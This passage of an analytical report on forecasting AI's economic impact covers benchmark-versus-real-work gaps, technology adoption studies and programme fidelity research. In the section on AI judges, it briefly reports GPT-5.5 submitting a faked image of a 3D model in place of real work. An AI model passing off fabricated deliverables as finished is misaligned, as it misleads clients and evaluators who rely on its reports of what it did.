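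The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, consists of 240 real freelance projects such as product animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the model's work is at least as good as what the paid professional delivered. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7% of the projects, and the best agent at the time, Manus, succeeded on 2.5%.

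So within about a month the same model scored 38.8% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes such differences to the content and context of the tasks. A GDPval task is a single request with the necessary files attached. Remote Labor Index projects are whole commissions that take professionals a median of 11.5 hours, and together they involve 72 types of file, many of which need specialist software. A client may also reject a whole project because part of it is missing. Scale AI examined the failed submissions and found that 45.6% were below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with cut-off videos, missing source files or empty folders.

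Scores on the Index have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 three newer models had outscored every earlier one, with GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. The organisation's newsletter, *AISN #76*, gives 16.1% for Fable 5. According to one Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls interrupted the test after Fable 5 had attempted 218 of the 240 projects. If it had failed the remaining 22, its score would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of the others.

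### Why scores run ahead of work

Automatic tests miss qualities such as readable code, and using an AI model as the judge does not yet solve the problem. 新智元 reports that the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges on the Remote Labor Index after calibrating them on older models. The judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one project GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D file. Judging such work takes the same skill with professional software that AI models lack when doing it. A forecaster can therefore put some trust in AI judges' rankings but much less in their scores.

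Graders also reject correct work. Before OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular details that a correct patch need not have. One set of tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the task description does not mention, so correct patches that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

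These flaws lower scores and complicate METR's result, because METR assumed that a patch that failed the tests would also have failed review. METR checked this assumption on the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix. Correcting for that rate barely changed the gap. The sample is small, but it came from the maintainers themselves, so bad tests are unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

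Leaked answers raise benchmark scores but do not help a company whose fault nobody has fixed before. OpenAI began to suspect leaks when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task never mentioned. The model's written reasoning shows it remembered roughly which release of Django, a popular web framework, had introduced that parameter. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the task for at least some tasks.

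OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement but withdrew the recommendation within months. Scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months when OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Models must have passed some of the broken tasks, since otherwise no score could have exceeded roughly 70%. They could do so partly because some tests checked too little and accepted incomplete fixes, a fault that human reviewers found in 9.4% of the benchmark. Lax tests, like leaked answers, can therefore steepen the trend that a forecaster extends.

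Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. OpenAI points out that the bug reports and patches behind these benchmarks were written by people talking to one another, often at length, and that a benchmark reduces the conversation to one message. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) describes a small benchmark from September 2026 that tries to be more realistic. It sets ten tasks in private code licensed from real companies, such as correcting bills and moving customers to a new system, and the model has to learn the company's own rules. The best model, Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%. Using private code rules out leaked solutions, but ten tasks are very few, and they may be harder than those in SWE-Bench Pro. The difference between 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 38.8% on Real-SWE is therefore not a reliable measure of how much realistic conditions lower scores.

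Most work has no benchmark. GDPval covers 44 occupations, while American labour statistics list more than 800, and SWE-bench covers one activity within one occupation. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize most tests of AI agents for covering a single domain, such as coding or law. They also object to choosing domains by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas where they expect the strongest models to matter most, including chip design, biology and finance. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection is reasonable for comparing the best models but a drawback for forecasting national output, since the omitted sectors employ millions of people.

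GDPx ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first among recent models, while Epoch's staff put it 17 points behind Fable 5.2. Both results could be right for the tasks they are based on, so employers choosing a model and forecasters choosing a score need to know what those tasks were.

### Accurate predictions that did not help patients

This problem arose earlier in medicine, with tools that predict a patient's risk of an illness or complication. An accurate prediction changes the outcome only if someone sees the warning in time, the warning contains something the doctor didn't already know, and there is a treatment that works better when started early.

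A 2021 review by Zhou et al. in *npj Digital Medicine* collected 65 randomised trials of such tools, built with either traditional statistics or machine learning. Most of the tools had performed well during development, but in nearly two-fifths of the trials, patients whose care involved the tool did no better than those receiving standard care.

Sometimes the accuracy itself was lower in hospitals than developers had reported. In the same year, Wong and colleagues tested a widely used American tool that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on the records of one large hospital system. The usual measure of such a tool is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, where 50% is no better than guessing. The developer had reported 76% to 83%, but Wong and colleagues found 63%. The tool missed two-thirds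 of the patients who had sepsis.

Newer trials have gone better. A 2024 review by Han and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* counted 86 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice, and 81% reported success on their main outcome. However, that outcome was usually how well doctors detected or diagnosed something, and the review could include only published trials. Fewer trials have measured the outcomes that matter to patients. In a Taiwanese hospital trial with nearly 16,000 patients, an AI system read heart tracings and alerted doctors to people at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, AI support helped find more cancers while radiologists spent far less time reading scans, and slightly fewer women developed a cancer between screenings.

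In both successes, a correct answer had an obvious next step, because the alert went to a doctor who could order intensive care and the breast scan went to a radiologist who would have read it anyway. Benchmarks for medical AI systems usually test the answer but not the step that follows.

### Work that a computer can check

Some large programming jobs have gone as well as high benchmark scores would suggest. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, the program he created to run JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the move took 11 days with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. The newsletter Engineer's Codex reported in November 2026 that GitHub had rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with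 a team in support. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

Rewriting a program suits current models because the old version already defines the correct output. An engineer can run both versions on thousands of inputs and compare the outputs without human judgment. The model can use each mismatch to decide where to look next. The models METR tested had one attempt and no feedback, but a model rewriting a program can get nearly unlimited automatic feedback. Users also care mostly about whether the new program behaves like the old one, so the automatic check is close to a test of what matters in real use.

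Much other work can't be checked this way, because there is no single correct research plan or logo for a program to compare a new one with. In Epoch's tests, too, models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended work.

The two rewrites are successes that people chose to report. Nobody has counted the rewrites that engineers started and abandoned in 2026, and a program that behaves like the old one can still be hard to maintain. The two cases show that models can do months of a team's work in the right conditions, but a forecaster can't infer from them how much of the economy offers those conditions.

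### Whether the gap is closing

METR's own data lean slightly towards a widening gap. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the share of patches that maintainers accepted grew 9.6 points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests, though the standard error was 5.5 points. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if only the models that led the field at their release are included, and it reverses for scikit-learn, one of the three projects. METR calls its evidence for a widening gap weak, which seems right.

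The gap in percentage points between benchmark scores and performance on real work can close partly because no score can exceed 100%. Once models have nearly mastered a benchmark, any progress on real work narrows the gap. Researchers then introduce a harder benchmark, and the gap has to be measured again. Tracking performance on real work by itself is more informative.

On that view progress has been fast. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026. Some of the rise came from changes in the setup rather than better models. According to The Decoder, the newer agents worked with a second AI agent that reviewed each result like a demanding client and sent it back for revision. They also had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, against $50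 for the others, which is still far less than the professionals' average fee of about $600. A company that deploys a model can add a reviewer and a bigger budget too, so these gains are real, but a forecaster should not credit them all to the model. Even with this help, more than four-fifths of the projects failed, and The Decoder notes that none of the three Fable 5 results shown in the announcement would pass as finished work.

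新智元 reports that the time a job takes a person is a good guide to its difficulty for AI in fields such as programming, but was a poor one on the Remote Labor Index. Forecasters often rank tasks by this measure, expecting AI systems to master short tasks before longer ones. A forecast that "models can now do eight-hour tasks" may therefore be accurate for software and wrong for animation.

The leading Claude model rose from 65% in Epoch's October round to 82% in November, while the leading GPT model stayed at 65%. In the same weeks, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), eight points above Fable 5.1. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend. The averages may also understate progress, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. Before the October round, it dropped a basic chart-making task because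 Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work.

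## Adoption: who starts using it and how fast

Epoch's staff could hand their charts to a model as soon as they saw that it worked. Most organisations are slower to act on a good result, and many never do, even when they ran the test themselves. The best evidence comes from *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024), which reports a follow-up of 73 randomised nudge trials run by 67 departments in 30 American cities between 2015 and 2019. The cities adopted the tested improvement after only 27% of the trials.

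### Letters that worked and letters that cities kept sending

These improvements were about as easy to adopt as an innovation can be. Typically, a department had tested new wording for a letter, email or text message, such as one asking people to pay an overdue fine or register a business online. Its staff had helped design the trial, and legal and political objections had come up before it started. From March 2021, the researchers spent a year asking each department what it was now sending, and got an answer for all 73 trials. They counted a trial as adopted if the department had used at least one of the tested versions afterwards, even if it had since stopped.

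| Feature of the trial | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 25% |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 30% |
| Smaller city / larger city | 22% / 32% |
| Original staff had left / at least one remained | 19% / 33% |
| City had not sent such a message before the trial | 12% (6 of 52) |
| City already sent the message and the trial changed it | 67% (14 of 21) |

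A department whose trial had failed was almost as likely to adopt the new wording as one whose trial had clearly succeeded. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, but with 73 trials a difference of that size could be due to chance. The cities dropped two new messages that had raised the response by more than 20 percentage points. Evidence mattered more once a department had decided to adopt something. In five of the six cases where a department could choose between several tested versions, it chose the best one.

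Adoption depended most on whether the city already sent the message. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. A city must decide whether to send anything and what the message should say. A department that already posts a monthly notice about unpaid fines has made the first decision, and changing the wording takes an afternoon. If the message was created for the trial, someone has to set up a routine for sending it once the trial ends. The low adoption of new messages came entirely from cities that sent nothing after the trial.

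The gap was nearly the same for emails and texts, which cost almost nothing to send, as for paper. This rules out printing and postage as the main cause, even though an existing letter is already in the budget and a new one is not. Staff time remains a possible cause, since even an email takes some, and DellaVigna and colleagues list thin staffing among the possible sources of inertia.

The gap was just as large between trials in the same city, which rules out differences between city governments as the explanation, though departments that already sent messages may have been better run. With every available control included, the adoption rate was 60 percentage points higher where a message already existed (standard error 15), so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 30 to 90. The researchers could not randomly assign which cities had an existing letter. A city may care more about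 the things it already writes to people about, and no control fully removes that possibility.

The researchers also asked city employees what would help them most to adopt successful nudges. The employees ranked priority from decision-makers above money, staff, training and logistical help. Stronger evidence and simple reminders came last.

If the cities had adopted every effective nudge, the average outcome would have improved by 2.70 percentage points. With the nudges they did adopt, the estimated improvement was 0.89 points, a third as much. The loss from non-adoption comes on top of the scale-up penalty, which is measured only in programmes that were rolled out.

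Adoption rates are similar in other settings. Of 41 development projects funded by USAID, the American aid agency, 24% reached more than a million people, and projects that used an established distribution channel did better. In a trial with Pakistani football manufacturers, only 14% of firms took up a cutting method that wasted less material. The owners stood to gain, but they paid their cutters by the piece, and the new method slowed the cutters down at first. Adoption rose when the researchers paid workers a bonus for learning it. The people who decide whether a tool gets used are often not the people who profit from it, and the same problem may arise when a company buys AI licences for staff who fear for their jobs.

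### Where the 17 years come from

*Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) traces the often-repeated claim that medical research takes 17 years to reach practice to a chapter that Balas and Boren published in 2000. The chapter had more than 2,200 citations by April 2025. Of 135 recent papers that cited it, 77 cited it for the 17-year figure.

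Balas and Boren reached the 17-year figure by adding up delays from studies of different steps, such as the wait for publication and the wait for a textbook to mention the finding. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years for its step. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, point out that including the whole range gives a total of 17 to 23 years. They reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research and found that only Balas and Boren's followed the process as far as use in practice.

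A second calculation in the same chapter is easier to interpret. For nine medical procedures, Balas and Boren took the year of the landmark trial and a later figure for the share of eligible patients who received the procedure. They assumed that nobody received it when the trial came out. Use grew by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, so reaching half of the patients would take 50 / 3.2, or about 15.6 years. The finding took roughly 6.3 of those years to appear in reviews and textbooks, which leaves 9.3 years from then until half of the patients received the procedure.

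The 15.6-year figure is the time until half of patients benefit, assuming that use grows in a straight line. It depends on the chosen threshold: with 80% instead of 50%, the same rate of growth would give 25 years.

The delay also varies too much for an average to be useful. Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026) report one estimate of the time from publication to a clinical guideline that ranges from 0 to 49 years, with a median of 8. They plan a new measurement in *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?* Sometimes doctors adopt a treatment before there is evidence for it. Morris and colleagues mention that doctors gave lidocaine preventively after heart attacks for 25 years with no proof that it worked. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* discusses how the COVID-19 vaccines shortened the expected wait from years to months, though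 they drew on decades of earlier laboratory work.

Newer estimates of the same kind are only a little lower. Khan and colleagues made one for five cancer control practices, including mammography and the HPV vaccine. *So what?* summarises their result as 13 to 21 years, with an average of 15.

*Tracing the path of 37,050 studies into practice across 18 specialties* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) checked which articles were cited between 2011 and 2020 in UpToDate, an online reference that doctors consult while treating patients. Half of the cited articles were added within a year of publication, as were three-quarters of the cited phase III trials, the large trials that test whether a treatment works. But in nine of the 18 specialties, fewer than one in ten phase III trials were ever cited, and even in internal medicine, which had the highest rate, only 36% were. A citation in UpToDate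 doesn't mean that doctors prescribe the treatment, but the pattern matches the city trials, where most findings were never adopted and the rest were adopted quickly. An average delay can include only the findings that were adopted, so it doesn't show how many never were. A forecaster needs to estimate both the probability of adoption and the delay if it happens.

### The S-shaped curve

Economists and marketers usually draw adoption as an S. Few people use a new product at first, growth speeds up as they see others using it, and it slows again when few potential users are left. The simplest formula for this is the logistic curve:

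F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

F(t) is the share of people or firms using the technology at time t. K is the ceiling, the share that will ever use it, and t₀ is when use reaches half the ceiling. The speed is set by b, with use taking about 4.4/b years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

Electric motors, for example, took nearly two decades after their first demonstration to reach 5% of American manufacturing, and about two more to reach 50%, according to *diffusion of new technologies* (2011). If the ceiling was 100%, b was about 0.15 a year, and the curve would reach 90% about 15 years after the halfway point, or about 55 years after the demonstration.

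The Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969 to predict sales of household goods, adds a reason for the shape:

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + q × F(t)

Here F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and f(t) is the rate at which they are adopting now, so the left side is the chance that someone who has not yet adopted does so at this moment. The coefficient p covers people who decide for themselves, perhaps after seeing an advertisement, and a free trial raises it. The coefficient q covers imitation, which has a larger effect as more people adopt, and it is high for products that people see their colleagues using. Multiplying F(t) by m, the total number of people who will ever adopt, gives the number of adopters so far. Typical values for consumer products are about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, which put adoption at 4% of the eventual total after one year, 33% after five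 and 81% after ten.

Adoption delays look shorter for later technologies, although the sources measure different things. Electricity reached American farms more than 30 years after it reached the cities, according to Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. Most American homes did not have a personal computer until 20 years after the first mass-market model appeared in 1981. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with newer ones spreading faster. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri estimated the delay for 25 technologies in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022). Cotton-spinning machines took an average of 130 years to reach a country, synthetic fibre took 29 and the internet took 6, according to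 Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018).

Comin and Mestieri distinguish when a technology arrives in a country from how much the country then uses it. Arrival dates have converged, while the gap in use between rich and poor countries has widened. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find that a technology's spread does not follow a logistic curve when researchers measure how heavily people use it. An S-curve may therefore fit the share of offices that own a computer but not the hours people spend working on one.

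### AI use by firms, workers and consumers

The most careful official data on business use of AI in the United States come from a Census Bureau survey sent to firms every two weeks. The share of firms that reported using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.7% by August 2025.

Those two readings show why early data make poor long-range forecasts. Logistic curves with ceilings of 100% and 30% both pass through them. For August 2026 the first curve gives 15.6% and the second 14.3%, a difference that a survey could easily miss, but for August 2030 they give 62% and 28%. Early data provide a good deal of information about b but almost none about the ceiling K, which matters most for the eventual economic effect.

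The measured adoption rate also depends on how the survey words the question. Late in 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function rather than in producing goods or services, and the share of firms saying yes jumped to roughly 17%. The new wording added about as much as two years of growth had. The survey also counts every firm equally, so a bakery with four employees weighs as much as a bank. A survey for the 2025 AI Index, cited in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026), found that 78% of organisations used AI. Its respondents included far more large companies, so both figures can be correct measures of "AI adoption".

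Workers report more AI use than firms do. Appel and colleagues cite a 2025 Gallup survey in which 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, about double the share in 2023. That figure includes people who used it only a few times a year. Only 19% of employees used AI at least a few times a week, and 8% used it daily, which is one in five of the 40% counted as users. These shares have almost certainly risen since, because the survey predates the agents of 2026.

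In implementation science, adoption by an organisation normally comes before reach among its staff. With chatbots the order is often reversed, because anyone with a browser can start using one before their employer has a policy. This explains part of the difference between the firm and worker surveys. Licence counts can therefore miss much of the use, and user counts can include many people whose company has changed nothing.

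Adoption varies widely between occupations. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations that ChatGPT seemed likely to affect, and found that 79% of software developers had used it, compared with 34% of financial advisers. Many non-users said that their employer restricted it or that they needed training first.

Somerstep and colleagues tried to compare how much people use AI at work with what it can do. To measure use, they matched about 790,000 work-related ChatGPT conversations to the tasks in O\*NET, the US government's list of what each occupation does. To measure capability, they gave an agent built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 thousands of simulated office jobs from nine occupations. In general, the agent could complete the required steps in a larger share of the jobs than people were using AI for. Only 0.4% of occupations showed AI use in at least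 three-quarters of their tasks, compared with 4% in an earlier index from Anthropic.

Both sides of that comparison are weak. The conversations come from a free public service and include models as old as GPT-3.5, so they miss what people do with a company's own tools. Kimi also wrote the simulated jobs and played both the user and the software. Many scenarios it finished contained errors of detail, with only about 60% of the required tool calls correct. The study supports the claim that use is shallow across most occupations better than it supports any estimate of the gap's size.

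The depth of use also varies by country, much as Comin and Mestieri found for older technologies. Appel and colleagues compared each country's share of conversations with Anthropic's Claude with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of conversations was 4.6 times its share of population, and India's was 0.27 times. Within the United States, Utah ranked second in use relative to population, close behind Washington, DC, so income alone does not explain the differences. The data cover only Claude, so a country that prefers a rival product will appear to use AI less than it does.

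Consumers can adopt AI much faster than firms. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in September 2026. Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada, a little under 3% of the population, had set up accounts, according to Mark Zuckerberg in CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). They didn't need a budget or a manager's approval, and Meta could offer the agent to people who already used its other apps. But setting up an account takes only minutes, and Zuckerberg's figure does not show how many people still use Muse.

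Companies, by contrast, have bought AI tools faster than they have changed how people work. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports that in November 2026 executives were spending billions of dollars on these tools and mostly did not know what to do next. One participant at a dinner for personnel managers had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought. Some managers thought they would have to redesign entire workflows.

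### The "normal technology" dispute

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI will spread no faster than people and organisations can change, which will take decades for the most consequential uses. They distinguish between improving models, building products with them, and the slower process of people learning to use those products and reorganising their work. A model can improve in months without speeding up adoption. Regulation and caution slow adoption further in fields such as medicine, where errors do serious harm.

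The electrification of factories is the main precedent cited for slow AI adoption. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The large gains came decades later, when engineers gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building around the flow of work. That took new buildings, new managers and workers with different training. By this analogy, a company that gives everyone a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory that replaced its steam engine but kept the shafts and belts.

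Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI has spread unusually fast. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But a computer was a large expense in the early 1980s, while a chatbot is free to try. When the 40% figure came out in 2024, generative AI assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They write that its adoption, measured by hours, could well have been slower than the PC's.

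Their critics see at least three differences from electricity. AI runs on computers, phones and networks that are already in place, and people can use it by typing or speaking. It improves every few months, so a product that a company rejected in spring may be much better by autumn. It can also help with its own adoption by reading a company's documents, writing code to connect two systems and training staff. Appel and colleagues also make the first two points, and they credit the economist Anton Korinek with a version of the third, that AI might take the role skilled workers used to play in figuring out how to apply a new technology.

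The data on "any use" support the critics. AI reached in two years a level of use that took the internet around five, and the free trial that makes the comparison with PCs unfair is also a reason to expect quick uptake. The city trials support the critics too, since a message that fitted an existing routine had a 67% chance of adoption, and an AI feature added to a word processor resembles the reworded letter. But the same trials suggest that uses needing a new routine will do far worse, and according to Peck, companies are stuck on these uses.

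The critics' second argument, based on fast improvement, has less support. A company that already uses a model can switch to a better one in a day, so existing users benefit from improvement quickly. It is less clear that improvement attracts new users, because city departments hardly responded to how well their own letters had performed, and their staff ranked stronger evidence near the bottom of what would help. Fast improvement can also give a manager a reason to wait for the next model.

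Self-integration matters most for long-range forecasts, but adoption data can't yet show how much it will speed adoption. Appel and colleagues found that businesses needed to supply the right background information for complex uses, and concluded that some would have to modernise their data and reorganise first. An agent can do much of that tedious work. However, city staff ranked their leaders' attention above logistical help and staffing, and an agent can't make leaders take an interest. It also can't accept legal responsibility. Rob Hornby of the consulting firm AlixPartners told Axios that companies potentially liable for an agent's mistakes were stopping the activity. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic called "natural resistance to change within organizations" an obstacle to its growth.

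The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a harder objection in December 2025, arguing that slow diffusion is an excuse for models that are not good enough. In his view, a truly capable AI worker would be easier to bring in than a human one, because it could read all of a company's files and messages within minutes. If firms are not taking on AI workers at scale, the most likely reason is that the workers can't do the job. Epoch's tests fit that explanation well, since no model met the standard for an employee on any task. The difference between occupations fits it too. Programming made up 36% of Claude use in August 2025, and Peck reports little doubt in late 2026 that AI has changed software engineering. If organisations were the main limit everywhere, software companies should also have been slow to adopt AI.

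Patel's argument doesn't explain the city letters, though. The changes to the letters were proven, cheap and approved in advance, yet 70% of the clear successes were not adopted. Competition may push firms harder than it pushes city governments, but the Pakistani manufacturers were competing with one another and most of them did not adopt the better cutting method. Weak products and slow organisations both hold adoption back, and a survey that records only whether a firm uses AI can't distinguish between them.

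A forecast is more reliable if it separates uses by what they require of the organisation. For an AI feature inside software that people already use every day, recent adoption in programming and consumer apps suggests wide use within a year or two once the feature works. For uses that need a new workflow, someone accountable for mistakes and a manager who wants the change, the cities' 12% is a better starting point than their 67%, and the delay is likely to be several years. AI agents may shorten that delay, but as of late 2026 the evidence does not show by how much.

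## Fidelity: whether people use it as intended

The city letters worked the same way no matter who posted them, but most interventions depend on what people do after adopting them. A school that buys a reading programme and skips half the lessons has low fidelity to the version that researchers tested. Researchers usually tested chatbots by giving the model a complete, carefully written question and marking its answer, but few people write that carefully when they want quick help.

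### Adherence, dose and quality

Researchers usually split fidelity into adherence (whether people follow the intended steps), dose (how much of the intervention they deliver or receive) and quality (how well they deliver it). Suppose a company tells its developers to read every AI-written patch before merging it. Adherence is whether they read the patches, dose is how many they read, and quality is whether they would notice a fault. A developer who scrolls through every patch in ten seconds does well on adherence and dose but poorly on quality, so faults still get through.

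Durlak and DuPre (2008), in *Implementation Matters*, reviewed programmes for children and teenagers and listed eight aspects of implementation. One is fidelity, by which they mean only adherence. The other seven are dose, quality, participants' attention, how distinct the programme is from others, whom it reaches, what changes staff make to it, and what help the comparison group gets. In one set of child psychotherapy studies, effects were half as large when the comparison children also received some treatment.

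Researchers measure adherence and dose by asking staff or sending an observer. Asking is cheaper, but staff reports may be unreliable. In one drug-prevention study, the dose teachers reported was related to none of the three outcomes, while the dose observers recorded was related to all three. In another study, reported dose was related to none of three outcomes and observed dose to two. Few studies have compared the methods directly.

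AI products have an advantage in measuring fidelity because they can log every message. Logs measure dose accurately with little effort. They are less useful for measuring quality, since a log entry looks much the same whether the user read the answer or ignored it.

### How much delivery matters

Durlak and DuPre found 542 evaluations, published up to the end of 2006, that related a programme's delivery to its results. Five meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, had already included 483 of them. In a meta-analysis of 59 mentoring studies, programmes that monitored their own delivery had an average effect of 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 for the rest. Anti-bullying programmes that monitored delivery had twice the effect of those that did not.

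Across 46 drug-prevention programmes, the average effect was 0.02, which is practically nothing. Derzon and colleagues used a regression to estimate what the effect would have been if every programme had run consistently and intensively and the comparison pupils had received no other help. Their estimate was 0.24, twelve times as large, but nobody has observed such an effect. Part of the increase comes from assuming away the comparison pupils' other help, which makes a programme look better without helping its participants any more.

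Durlak and DuPre examined the other 59 studies one by one. In 45 of them, better delivery was associated with better results on at least half of the outcomes. Eight of the remaining 14 had little variation in delivery, so a relationship would have been hard to detect.

This is strong evidence that better delivery and better results are correlated, but weaker evidence of how much improving delivery would improve results. A well-run school with a stable staff will probably deliver a programme better than a chaotic one, and its pupils would probably do better even without the programme. Programmes that monitor delivery may also have more money. The twofold and threefold differences are therefore probably larger than the gain a badly run site would get from improving its delivery.

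Programmes often produced good results when staff delivered around 60% of the design. Few studies got above 80%, and none got 100% from every provider. Providers within the same study commonly differed by 20 to 40 percentage points, and in the most extreme case by 87. A forecast that assumes everyone will use a tool as its designers intended therefore assumes better delivery than any of these studies achieved.

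### Targeted instruction and the implementation factor

Noam Angrist and Rachael Meager's *Implementation Matters* (which shares its main title with Durlak and DuPre's paper) shows how to include delivery in estimates of a programme's effect. It concerns targeted instruction, in which schools group children by what they can already do instead of by age. A nine-year-old who cannot subtract practises subtraction while her classmates learn division. Published trials all found benefits, ranging from 0.07 to 0.78 standard deviations.

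Angrist and Meager obtained the original data from eight study arms in India and Kenya, with nearly 75,000 pupils. Take-up, which they measured by attendance and by whether the teaching materials were in the classroom, ranged from 8% to 90%. Their model is a multiplication:

realised effect = m × θ

The latent effect, θ, is what the programme achieves when fully delivered, and the implementation factor, m, is the share of the programme that was delivered, from 0 to 1. A trial that compares everyone offered the programme with everyone not offered it measures only the product of θ and m.

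In one trial in Uttar Pradesh, for example, only 8% of the children offered the classes attended, and the effect on everyone offered them was 0.04. This fits a powerful programme that few children received (m = 0.08, θ = 0.5). Without the attendance figure, the same result could also mean a nearly useless programme that every child attended (m = 1, θ = 0.04). If the realised effect is exactly zero, the result alone cannot show whether m or θ is zero. Knowing m usually makes it possible to work out θ, but not when m is zero, because a programme that nobody received provides no information about its latent effect. Angrist and Meager checked education trials in developing countries from 2019 to 2022 and found that only 12.1% reported take-up or an effect adjusted for it.

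The usual adjustment estimates the effect on people who took up the programme because it was offered, called the treatment-on-the-treated effect. In the simplest case, this is the effect on everyone offered the programme divided by the share who took it up.

| Study arm | Who taught | Effect on everyone offered | Effect on those who took it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2005 | Teachers | 0.14 | 0.24 |
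| Bihar, 2008 | Teachers | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Haryana, 2012 | Teachers | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Maharashtra, 2001 | Volunteers | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Uttar Pradesh, 2005 | Volunteers | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Bihar, 2008 | Volunteers | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Uttar Pradesh, 2012, 20-day camps | Volunteers | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Uttar Pradesh, 2012, 10-day camps | Volunteers | 0.43 | 0.78 |

Among the volunteer arms, effects that differed tenfold before the adjustment were mostly between 0.74 and 0.78 after it. Angrist and Meager report I², the share of the variation between studies that reflects real differences in effect rather than chance. It fell from 95.6% to 0% for the volunteer arms and was about zero before and after the adjustment for the teacher arms.

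Across all eight arms, however, I² fell only from 94.6% to 78.7%. Take-up explains why the volunteer programmes differed from one another, but not why volunteers averaged 0.76 and teachers 0.21. Angrist and Meager call that an open question. Forecasting the results of a ninth programme would require knowing who would teach it as well as how many children would attend.

### How far to trust the estimate

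There are only eight arms, five of them volunteer arms. An I² of 0% means that the estimates differ no more than they would by chance, but they are noisy enough that chance alone could produce large differences. For example, the adjusted estimate of 0.47 from Uttar Pradesh has a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 1.20. Angrist and Meager also fitted a Bayesian model, which allows for uncertainty about take-up as well as effects. In that model, the standard deviation of the true effect across volunteer programmes could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.93.

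The model estimates an average latent effect of 0.42 standard deviations across all the arms. For programmes that were taken up and also grouped the children properly, the estimate is 0.85, with an interval from 0.38 to 1.41. That estimate relies on the three arms that recorded grouping, where the share done as designed ranged from 23% to 83%. An earlier version, *The role of implementation in generalisability* (Angrist and Meager, 2022), used ten arms and estimated 0.39 and 0.80, so at least the averages changed little when the set of studies changed.

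The treatment-on-the-treated estimate also needs several assumptions:

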